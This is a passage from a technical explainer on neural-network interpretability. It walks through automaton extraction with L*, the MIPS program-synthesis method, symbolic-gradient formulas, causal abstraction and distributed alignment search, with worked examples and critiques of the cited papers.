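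Their alternative builds on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which one is accepted and the other rejected. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

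For parity, L* starts by testing the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a new state. The network then accepts 10 and rejects 11. This completes the table for the two-state automaton, which L* then proposes.

Equivalence queries are much harder, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, built from cells in the network's state space, starting with a single cell. They step through this automaton and the one L* proposes together, and if the two conflict, they run the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton is wrong about one of those strings, L* receives it as a counterexample and adds states. If the conflict comes from the cells instead, a small classifier splits one of them. After a coarse first split, each split adds only one cell.

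Every counterexample found this way is a real string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ. But the network can still differ from the two automata when they agree with each other. For the drifting parity network, cells split at 0.5 give the same two states as L*, so the search stops long before it reaches 227 ones.

The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages whose automata had five or ten states, and extracted exactly the target automaton from 36 of the networks. In one case the extraction stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

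The more important results came from networks that appeared to make no mistakes. One, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. This network did not yield a usable automaton either. One proposed automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings.

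Another network was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered between them. It was also 100% accurate, on 20,000 training and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton of the target language, which agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. Stopping there would have given a short and apparently perfect description. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts aca11, which contains none of the digits from 2 to 5. When time ran out after 400 seconds, the proposed automaton had 118 states. Both automata agreed with the network on every training string, so the training data gave no basis for choosing between them.

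A perfect test score does not rule out errors, even on strings drawn in the same way as the test set. A network that errs on 0.15% of such strings has about a 5% chance of classifying 2,000 of them correctly. In the email experiment, the negative examples were addresses with up to nine random changes, so very short strings without an @ were probably rare in both sets. Weiss and colleagues conclude that test-set evidence should be treated with "extreme caution". Their search finds errors but does not measure how common they are.

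They also tried balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can recognise at unlimited depth. With each counterexample, L* learned one more level of nesting. Its proposed automata reached eight levels, against two or three with random sampling. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

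When a network's behaviour is complicated, the method becomes very slow and produces large automata. Weiss and colleagues argue that this size reflects the network, since every state is there because of a concrete input. *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* later applied the same two kinds of query to a network that classifies images of handwritten digits.

### From states to a program

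An automaton can be correct but much longer than necessary. To keep a running total of up to 1,000, an automaton needs a separate state for every total, while a program needs one line, "add the new number". *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that automatically converts a recurrent network into a Python program.

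MIPS first trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest that performs a task without error on a test batch of 65,536 examples. One part of the network computes the new state from the old state and the input, and another computes the output from the state.

The next step is to simplify the weights. The previous section derived two symmetries of ReLU units, reordering and rescaling. A linear state update has many more, because no ReLU ties the state to particular axes. Suppose a network has to store the last two numbers, u and v. It can store them as u and v, as u + v and u − v, or as any other pair of combinations from which both can be recovered, provided the other weights compensate. Training produces one of these forms more or less at random.

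MIPS converts the update into a standard form (the Jordan normal form) in which the components of the state interact as little as possible. It uses the remaining freedom to simplify how the input enters, and removes unnecessary constants. Finally, it rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which is not a symmetry because it can change the function slightly.

Without these simplification steps, the program extracted from a network that adds up the last five numbers has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it mixes them at every step. With simplification, all five start at 0. Each step stores the new number in the first variable, moves each older number to the next variable, and outputs the sum of the five.

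MIPS then looks for discrete values in the states that the network visits. It recognises two patterns:

- **Bits.** If the states form 2, 4, 8 or another power of two of clusters, each cluster stands for a combination of binary digits. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters (24 for four clusters) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
- **Whole numbers.** If the states lie on a regular grid, each position stands for one or more whole numbers. In an example from the paper, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart. They equal 1.5 × 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so MIPS reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

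When the states are discrete, a lookup table can replace the network, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. The parity example has two clusters and four table entries, and its formula is "h differs from x". Parity was one of the tasks MIPS solved.

For adding two binary numbers digit by digit, MIPS found four clusters, which it treated as an output digit and a carry digit. Its program combines the two input digits and the carry by the ordinary method of carrying. The output is 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network, which they tested only on a finite sample.

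In total, MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs, and 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved were beyond it. Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS had a network with 100% test accuracy and still didn't produce a correct program. Often a slightly harder version of a solved task was enough to defeat it:

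| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Parity of the last three bits | Parity of the last four bits |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Addition in base 2 | Addition in bases 3 to 7 |
| Absolute value of the latest number | Largest or smallest number so far |

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the states lie close to a grid, but noise or curvature shifts a few entries of the lookup table by a whole number, so no short formula fits, though a person can sometimes still guess the rule. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, store information in continuous values, so they have no discrete states to find.

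A task counts as solved if the program performs it with 100% accuracy. The network and program then agree on the test examples because both get them right. Like the comparison by Omlin and Giles, this test compares the program with the task rather than with the network, so it would not detect a network that departs from the program on lists longer than the 10 or 20 numbers in the benchmark. In their December 2024 journal article, Michaud and colleagues described the method as a proof of concept for small algorithmic tasks.

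### Equations for classifiers

The methods so far try to reproduce a network's output. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) looks for a formula that need not equal that output. A classifier may base its decision on a simple quantity g but output φ(g), where φ is a complicated function. Wetzel groups together all invertible functions of g, meaning those from whose output we can recover g, and looks for the simplest formula in the group.

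For example, sigmoid(x² + y² − 1) and tanh((x² + y²)³) both depend only on x² + y². Sigmoid is S-shaped like tanh, but runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Networks that compute these two expressions give different outputs, so they are not functionally equivalent, but they belong to the same equivalence class here.

To recognise members of a class, Wetzel uses gradients with respect to the inputs, rather than the weight gradients of the previous section. At each point, the gradient is an arrow in the direction in which the output rises fastest. By the chain rule,

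gradient of φ(g) = φ′(g) × gradient of g

The factor φ′(g) is a single number, so it changes the length of the arrow but not the line along which it points. Dividing the gradient by its length removes the factor:

| | sigmoid(x² + y² − 1) | tanh((x² + y²)³) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 0.40) | (1.51, 2.02) |
| Its length | 0.50 | 2.52 |
| Normalised gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

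If φ is decreasing, the arrow points the opposite way, so matching normalised gradients strictly covers only increasing φ.

Wetzel also argues for the converse, that two functions with the same normalised gradients everywhere must belong to the same class. His proof assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region without holes, but it also needs any two points with the same g to be joined by a path along which g is constant. Without this condition, the converse can fail, as when g = xy and f equals g except where x and y are both positive, where f = g + g². The normalised gradients of f and g agree at every point, but f is not a function of g, because g is 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while f is 2 at the first and 1 at the second.

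Wetzel first trains a classifier with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and removes the final sigmoid. He then computes the network's normalised gradient at each data point, except where the classifier is almost certain, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. A genetic algorithm builds formulas from the inputs, constants, arithmetic, sine and the exponential function, and varies them to bring their normalised gradients close to the network's. It returns a list of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate. The correct formula is often the one where the error drops most steeply.

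He tested this on data sets of 10,000 points with two classes, each produced by a known rule. These are the results for the first six:

| Rule for the first class | Recovered quantity |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂² (after squaring) |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ (after squaring) |
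| x₁ · exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ · exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ ÷ ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

Wetzel counts four of these as exact in form and two as good approximations. The second row deserves some caution because the search returned a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, which Wetzel then squared and rescaled, and squaring is invertible only where the sum keeps the same sign. He also prints the weights as −0.712 and 1, which would make the middle term negative, so one of the signs must be a misprint. In the fifth row, the correct formula did not stand out from its neighbours on the list, so someone who did not know the answer might have picked another.

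Wetzel describes the last row as a failure to learn the division, but the network may have learned something closer to the difference. A ratio of positive numbers is greater than 1 exactly when their difference is greater than 0, so both formulas sort every point into the same class and fit the labels equally well. So the formula that generated the data is not always the right standard for judging a description of the network.

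In a seventh experiment, both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1 in one class and below 1 in the other, so either product alone was enough to classify the data. Wetzel fitted a formula directly to the labels and got x₁x₂. When he applied the gradient method to a trained network, he got x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which correlated strongly with the network's output before the sigmoid. Neither product alone did. The two formulas can disagree on inputs that the data did not contain. For example, if x₁x₂ = 0.5 and x₃x₄ = 3, the sum is well above 2, its value when both products are 1, but x₁x₂ is below 1.

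The method describes one unit at a time, so it misses information spread over several. It also gives no information about functions of a single input, where every normalised gradient is 1 or −1. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024), by Patel and Wetzel, applies the same search to a network's internal representations.

Even when the search finds the right quantity, that quantity alone does not determine the output, because the method removes φ. Suppose both example functions choose the first class when their output exceeds 0.5. For sigmoid(x² + y² − 1) this happens when x² + y² is above 1, and for tanh((x² + y²)³) when it is above about 0.82. At (0.95, 0) the outputs are 0.48 and 0.63, so the two classifiers disagree, although x² + y² correctly describes both.

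Predicting outputs requires adding back φ, or at least the threshold. Wetzel considers this a minor task because it only involves plotting the network's output against g and fitting a curve in one variable. The plot can also be used to check g, since the points lie on a single curve if the output depends on g alone. In the example with g = xy, the plot would instead show two different outputs at g = 1. The fitted curve is reliable only over the range of g that the data cover.

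## The hierarchical equality task: building a symbolic description in steps

Wetzel's method finds the quantity that a classifier's output depends on but doesn't show how the network computes that quantity. Causal abstraction tests a description of the intermediate steps by changing the network's internal values during a run.

The standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects. The answer is True if both the first two and the last two match, or if neither pair does, and False if only one pair matches. So (△, △, □, □) and (△, □, △, □) are True, and (△, △, △, □) is False. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ and Y₂:

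```
object 1 ──┐
           ├──> Y₁: do the first two match? ──┐
object 2 ──┘                                  │

├──> Z: is Y₁ equal to Y₂?
object 3 ──┐                                  │
           ├──> Y₂: do the last two match? ───┘
object 4 ──┘
```

This is a causal diagram, in which each variable depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. For (△, △, △, □), Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False and the answer is False. If we set Y₁ to False, the answer becomes True, even though the four input objects haven't changed.

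### A network built to fit the algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* pairs this algorithm with a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights. The network takes each object as two numbers. The paper uses random numbers, but this example uses (1, 3) for △, (2, 1) for □ and (4, 2) for a pentagon.

The first hidden layer has eight units, four for each pair of objects. They compare the two objects number by number, with two units per comparison, as in the |a − b| network. For the pair (□, △), the four activations are 1, 0, 0 and 2. They add up to 3, the distance between the two codes, which is zero only if the objects match. The later layers combine the first pair's distance p and the last pair's distance q into a score:

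score = |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.1. The answer is False if the score is positive and True otherwise:

| Matching pairs | p and q | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 and 0 | 0 | True |
| One | 0 and 3 | 0.3 | False |
| Neither | 3 and 3 | −5.4 | True |

The paper swaps the two answers. This is presumably a mistake, because it would make the network wrong on every input.

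To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment map, or alignment for short. Here, the alignment determines the value of each variable in the algorithm from a group of units. The groups can't overlap, and some units may belong to none. In this network, Y₁ has the first four hidden units and Y₂ has the other four. Each variable is True when all its units are at zero. The units in later hidden layers belong to no variable.

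The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if the following holds for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Méloux and colleagues' consistency condition, from the first section, has the same form but covers only ordinary runs. Causal abstraction extends it to runs in which someone has changed an intermediate value.

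### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

*Causal Abstraction* shows that three operations are enough to carry out any alignment. The first, marginalization, drops variables and connects their inputs directly to the variables they fed into. In the hand-built network, we drop every hidden unit after the first layer. This leaves 18 variables: eight inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs (the score and a constant zero to compare it with). We have discarded the steps between the two distances and the score, so a network that computed the same score from those distances in a different way would look identical.

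The second operation, variable merge, turns each group of units into one variable, whose value is the list of its members' values. The 18 variables become seven, one for each object, one for each comparison and one for the answer. The merge keeps all the numbers, and the list (1, 0, 0, 2) is now a value of Y₁. But the units are no longer separate causes in the description, so a change to any of the four units in that group is a change to Y₁.

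The third operation, value merge, reduces the number of values a variable can take. With three shapes, Y₁ can be any of seven lists: a list of zeros for matching objects, and six others for the ordered pairs of different shapes. We relabel the list of zeros as True and the other six as False, which discards which shapes differed and by how much. We also replace the number codes with shapes and the two outputs with True or False. The result is the algorithm in the diagram.

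The six lists can share a label only because they have the same effect on the answer. If ε were 0.9, distances of 3 and 3 would give a score of −0.6, and distances of 3 and 4 would give 0.3. Both pairs differ in each case, but the first answer would be True and the second False. No rule that used only the two truth values could then predict the answer.

Marginalization also needs care when a model includes chance. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) allow dropping a variable from a causal diagram only if it does not feed two different variables. Otherwise the shorter diagram would omit a common cause.

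We can keep applying these operations because an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original model. Englberger and Dhami derive this property for both probabilistic and deterministic models. Dropping Y₂ from the algorithm leaves a description that computes the answer from Y₁ and the last two objects. If we drop Y₁ too, only the objects and the answer remain, as in Sun and Toneva's loosest case. This description fits even a network that has memorised the answers to all 81 inputs.

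*Causal Abstraction* builds a longer hierarchy from bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The first step drops the individual comparisons and keeps the list as it stands after each pass. The next step merges the successive values at each position, and the last keeps only the value they settle on. The resulting description maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one.

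### Swapping values between two runs

To test the definition, we have to intervene on the network. In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input and record the activations of one group of units. We then run it on a base input, overwrite that group with the recorded values, and let the network finish. We use values from another run because most combinations of values for the four units behind Y₁ never occur, and the alignment gives those combinations no meaning.

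Take (△, △, △, □) as the base and (□, △, △, △) as the source, and swap Y₁:

| Run | Units for Y₁ | Units for Y₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0.3 | False |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | False |
| Base with the source's Y₁ | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | −5.4 | True |

The same swap in the algorithm takes Y₁ = False from the source and keeps Y₂ = False from the base, so the algorithm predicts True. The network also outputs True. This prediction is demanding because the answer to both original inputs is False.

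Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

IIA = (number of swaps with the same answer from network and algorithm) ÷ (number of swaps)

With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 for swapping both variables from separate sources. The code published with the paper checks all of them, and the hand-built network matches the algorithm every time, so its IIA is 100%. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

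### Learning where the variables are

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units to swap, and there may be no separate group of units for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs that are 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1:

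- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8

Suppose an algorithm for this task stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables, and we align them with h₁ and h₂. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing x₁ with its source value should give True. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False.

The description is fine, but the alignment is wrong. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20°. If we rotate both runs' activations back by 20°, swap the first coordinate and then rotate forward again, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is True. With this alignment, IIA is 100%.

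Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically, in any number of dimensions. The user chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Copy the variable's dimensions from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
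3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only the rotation changes.

Whether a description passes can depend on how many dimensions each variable is assigned. In the first section, the description "subtract b from a, then drop the sign" failed when the activations changed from 3 and 0 to 2 and 1. That change is a distributed swap that takes the difference h₁ − h₂ from the input (4, 3) and keeps the sum h₁ + h₂ from (5, 2). If a − b is assigned both dimensions, the swap copies both activations from (4, 3), which are 1 and 0, and the output is 1, as the description predicts. But the description then passes trivially, because the swap replaces everything the output depends on.

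Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, then applied DAS to them. The objects were random vectors, and the networks made no errors, even on objects that were not in the training data. These IIA figures are for the network with 16 units per layer, with eight dimensions for each variable. Chance is about 50%.

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
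|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ and Y₂ | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Y₁ only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first layer fits the two-variable algorithm perfectly, and the later layers hardly fit it at all. We would expect this if the network compares the objects in its first layer and has combined the results by the second. All three algorithms solve the task, so we could not have distinguished them by their outputs alone.

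In the top row, the two variables together take up all 16 dimensions. Smaller shares do nearly as well, scoring 97% with two dimensions per variable and 88% with one. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the same swaps used to fit the rotation. Memorisation is unlikely to explain them, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers and there were 640,000 training examples.

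Alignments with whole units did much worse. A direct search reached 60% in the first layer, and the whole-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The direct search tried only groups of adjacent units, so it missed at least one better alignment. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32, which is too many to test, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

A high IIA doesn't establish what the dimensions contain. The dimensions for Y₁ could hold the truth value of "the first two objects match", or they could hold the two objects themselves, which the network would compare later. Geiger and colleagues searched within these dimensions for the identity of the first object. IIA was 51%, so they concluded that the network stores the relation itself.

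The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found this variable with an IIA of 100%. But the second search found the identity of the word inside the same dimensions, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so DAS had found a record of the two words rather than a stored relation.

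DAS can also find some structure in networks that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues could not raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but it rose in untrained networks with far more hidden units than inputs. They treat this experiment as a check that the method cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The rise in wide networks is also a reason to run the same search on an untrained network of equal width before relying on a high score. Maps more flexible than a rotation increase the risk of finding structure that the network did not learn.

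Researchers now use DAS on large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama's reasoning about cyclic concepts, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how models choose pronouns. The second paper points out that researchers using the standard method still have to search for the number of dimensions manually.

### Approximate abstraction and hidden errors

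Few trained networks fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure of partial fit. *Causal Abstraction* builds one from three choices:

- a measure of how similar the network's translated state is to the algorithm's state after an intervention
- a probability distribution over the interventions to test
- a statistic, such as the mean, that reduces the similarities to one number

If the number is above a chosen cutoff, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one such number, the fraction of tested swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same final answer.

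Comparing only final answers can hide errors in the steps before them. In hierarchical equality, the answer stays the same if Y₁ and Y₂ both flip. If the algorithm predicts that both are False after a swap but both are True in the network, the answer is True either way and the swap counts as a success. The comparison also ignores margins, so scores of −5.4 and −0.01 count as the same answer.

The choice of swaps matters even more. Suppose someone aligns Y₁ with a dead unit, so that swapping the unit's value never changes the output. The algorithm also predicts no change whenever Y₁ has the same value in the base and the source. If the three shapes are equally likely, this happens in 5 out of 9 cases, so the useless alignment gets an IIA of 56%. With 100 equally likely shapes, two objects rarely match, so Y₁ is nearly always False and the same alignment gets 98%. If we test only swaps in which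 Y₁ differs, it gets 0%. Geiger and colleagues limited this problem by balancing their data between True and False answers.

The test also depends on how many variables are swapped at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that swap each variable with probability p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the interventions much more severe, so the two settings test different claims about the same description. An IIA figure therefore means little unless the distribution of inputs and swaps is reported with it.

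The measured IIA also needs a margin of error. For n randomly chosen swaps, a standard bound puts the true IIA within √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if the measured IIA is 97%, the true one could be about 93%. The bound holds only if the number of swaps is fixed in advance. If researchers watch the result and stop when it looks good, Asiaee's simplest correction widens the margin to 9.5 points. In Asiaee's experiments, a more refined method needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps for the same certainty.

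Even an exact mean doesn't show where the failures are. A stricter version of approximate abstraction replaces the mean with the largest error, but then a single failed swap gives the same result as complete failure. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of inputs within which the swaps work. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between items in the input. Using DAS, they found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%.

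Li and colleagues then tested pairs of inputs in both directions and searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs passed. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but often failed between groups. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a place that holds only C can look the same as one that holds the answer. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a place that holds only C would have an IIA of 81%, close to the measured figure.

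This gave Li and colleagues the missing variable, "A and B". When they added it to the description, DAS found a place in the network that matched it almost perfectly, and an earlier place that matched it only partly. Grouping the inputs again for the earlier place suggested A as the next variable. This process added variables to a short description one at a time, the reverse of marginalization, which had started from the network and reduced it to a short description. However, Li and colleagues already knew the formula, which made it much easier to recognise what separated the groups.

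## XOR and name prediction: several algorithms that fit one network

When one description passes every swap, others may pass too. Researchers usually test only one or a few descriptions, so they would not notice. Méloux and colleagues looked for these other descriptions by training networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. This equals |a − b|. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and makes no errors. They searched the network in two ways.

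One search started from the network and listed every circuit that connects the inputs to the output. It ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for readings of each circuit, where a reading assigns a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every unit. A threshold on the unit's activation has to separate the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543.

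The other search starts from an algorithm. For each of two XOR formulas, it looks for groups of units that could hold the formula's intermediate values and scores every candidate by its IIA. Both formulas had candidates that scored 100%, 159 in total.

Méloux and colleagues print the details for another XOR network of the same size, which makes it possible to see where the readings come from. One of its circuits has two units in each hidden layer and 24 readings, including these two:

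| Unit | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | "Not both are 1" (above −0.003) | "Neither is 1" (above 0.321) |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | "Neither is 1" (above 0.693) | "Not both are 1" (above 0.230) |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | "The inputs match" (above 0.151) | "The inputs match" (above 0.151) |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | "Not both are 1" (above 0.777) | "The inputs differ" (above 0.987) |
| Output | Opposite of layer 2, unit 1 | Copy of layer 2, unit 2 |

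The first unit can have two meanings, depending on the threshold. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A threshold of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the other two, so the unit means "not both". A threshold of 0.321 separates the highest level from the other two, so the unit means "neither". A true-or-false variable can record only one of these two distinctions.

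Both readings describe every ordinary run correctly, but they differ on which unit the output depends on. We could tell them apart by replacing only the activation of layer 2, unit 2 with its value from an input that has the other answer. Under reading 1 the output should stay the same, and under reading 2 it should flip. Méloux and colleagues checked readings only on ordinary runs, a lenient test that partly explains the huge number of readings.

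IIA is stricter and leaves fewer candidates. XOR has 56 formulas that use "and", "or" and "not" up to three levels deep, and four of them reached an IIA of 100% somewhere in this network. Even four overstates the variety, because two of the formulas are the other two with their intermediate values negated ("not both" instead of "both", for example). That leaves two algorithms:

- **Short:** at least one input is 1, and not both are.
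- **Long:** "both" and "neither" are false, and at least one input is 1.

The long algorithm has the answer before its last check, which never changes the result of an ordinary run.

The published locations of these formulas also seem to conflict. One alignment for the short algorithm puts "at least one" in the third unit of the first layer, and one alignment for the long algorithm puts "neither" in that same unit. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping this unit makes "at least one" true in the short algorithm, so the output should be 1. In the long algorithm, the swap makes "neither" false, but "at least one" is in a different unit and stays false, so the output should be 0. The network can give only one of these outputs, so the two alignments can't both have an IIA of 100%. Either the list contains a mistake or the test was looser than the paper's definition.

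Other networks showed the same ambiguity. Across many networks with three units per hidden layer, the average network fitted 2.7 formulas, each in about 2.8 places. As the width grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced the output.

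### Completing a sentence with the right name

XOR on exact binary inputs has only four cases. Researchers often study the same problem in language models using a task called indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 gets more than 90% of such sentences right.

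A simple description of how a model might do this uses one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name. In the example, the repeated name comes first in the opening, so the answer is the second name.

We can test this description with a source sentence that uses other names and repeats the second one, such as "Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave the drink to". We swap the activations for the position variable from this sentence into the run on the first sentence. The answer should change from "Mary" to "John" if those activations store the position, but to "Anna" if they already store the name to output.

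### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm to any network

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to sit in whole units. DAS, the search from the previous section, also allows rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

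1. The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as sentences and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

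These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. ReLU networks can violate it, because a unit outputs zero for many different inputs, but they found no such collisions in the small networks they tested.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with three inputs, p, q and r, and an algorithm with one variable. The alignment map gives the layer new coordinates, here one for the variable and one spare. Since the three inputs produce different activations, the map can number them in both coordinates:

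| Run | Variable's coordinate | Spare coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 |
| q | 2 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 3 |
| p with q's variable | 2 | 1 |

A lookup table converts 1, 2 and 3 into the values of the algorithm's variable for p, q and r. The variable is therefore always readable, whatever the network does with its activations.

The last row is a swap. No ordinary run produces the coordinates (2, 1), so we can choose which activations they stand for. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts for this swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network is continuous, small changes to these activations leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from and each swap can have its own activations. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

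The map now contains the whole algorithm as a table. The network only has to supply a different activation for each input and some way of producing each output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and point out that the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They therefore tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a small invertible neural network. They trained it on swaps and measured IIA on held-out swaps. On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues had found that the two comparisons fitted the first layer much better than the later ones. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. In equality networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%, the most complex maps still reached over 80%.

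For name prediction, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the score can't be evidence that they were running the algorithm. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training, and the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately.

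Untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so these results go beyond what it proves. The proof needs that assumption because swapping a variable between a run and itself changes nothing, so no choice of map can correct a wrong answer in that case. Swaps between different inputs constrain the map less, and they make up nearly all of a typical test.

IIA still changed during training if the map was simple enough. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000:

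| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to 100% throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Close to 100% at most steps, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% as training proceeds |
| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy and is close to 100% only at the end |

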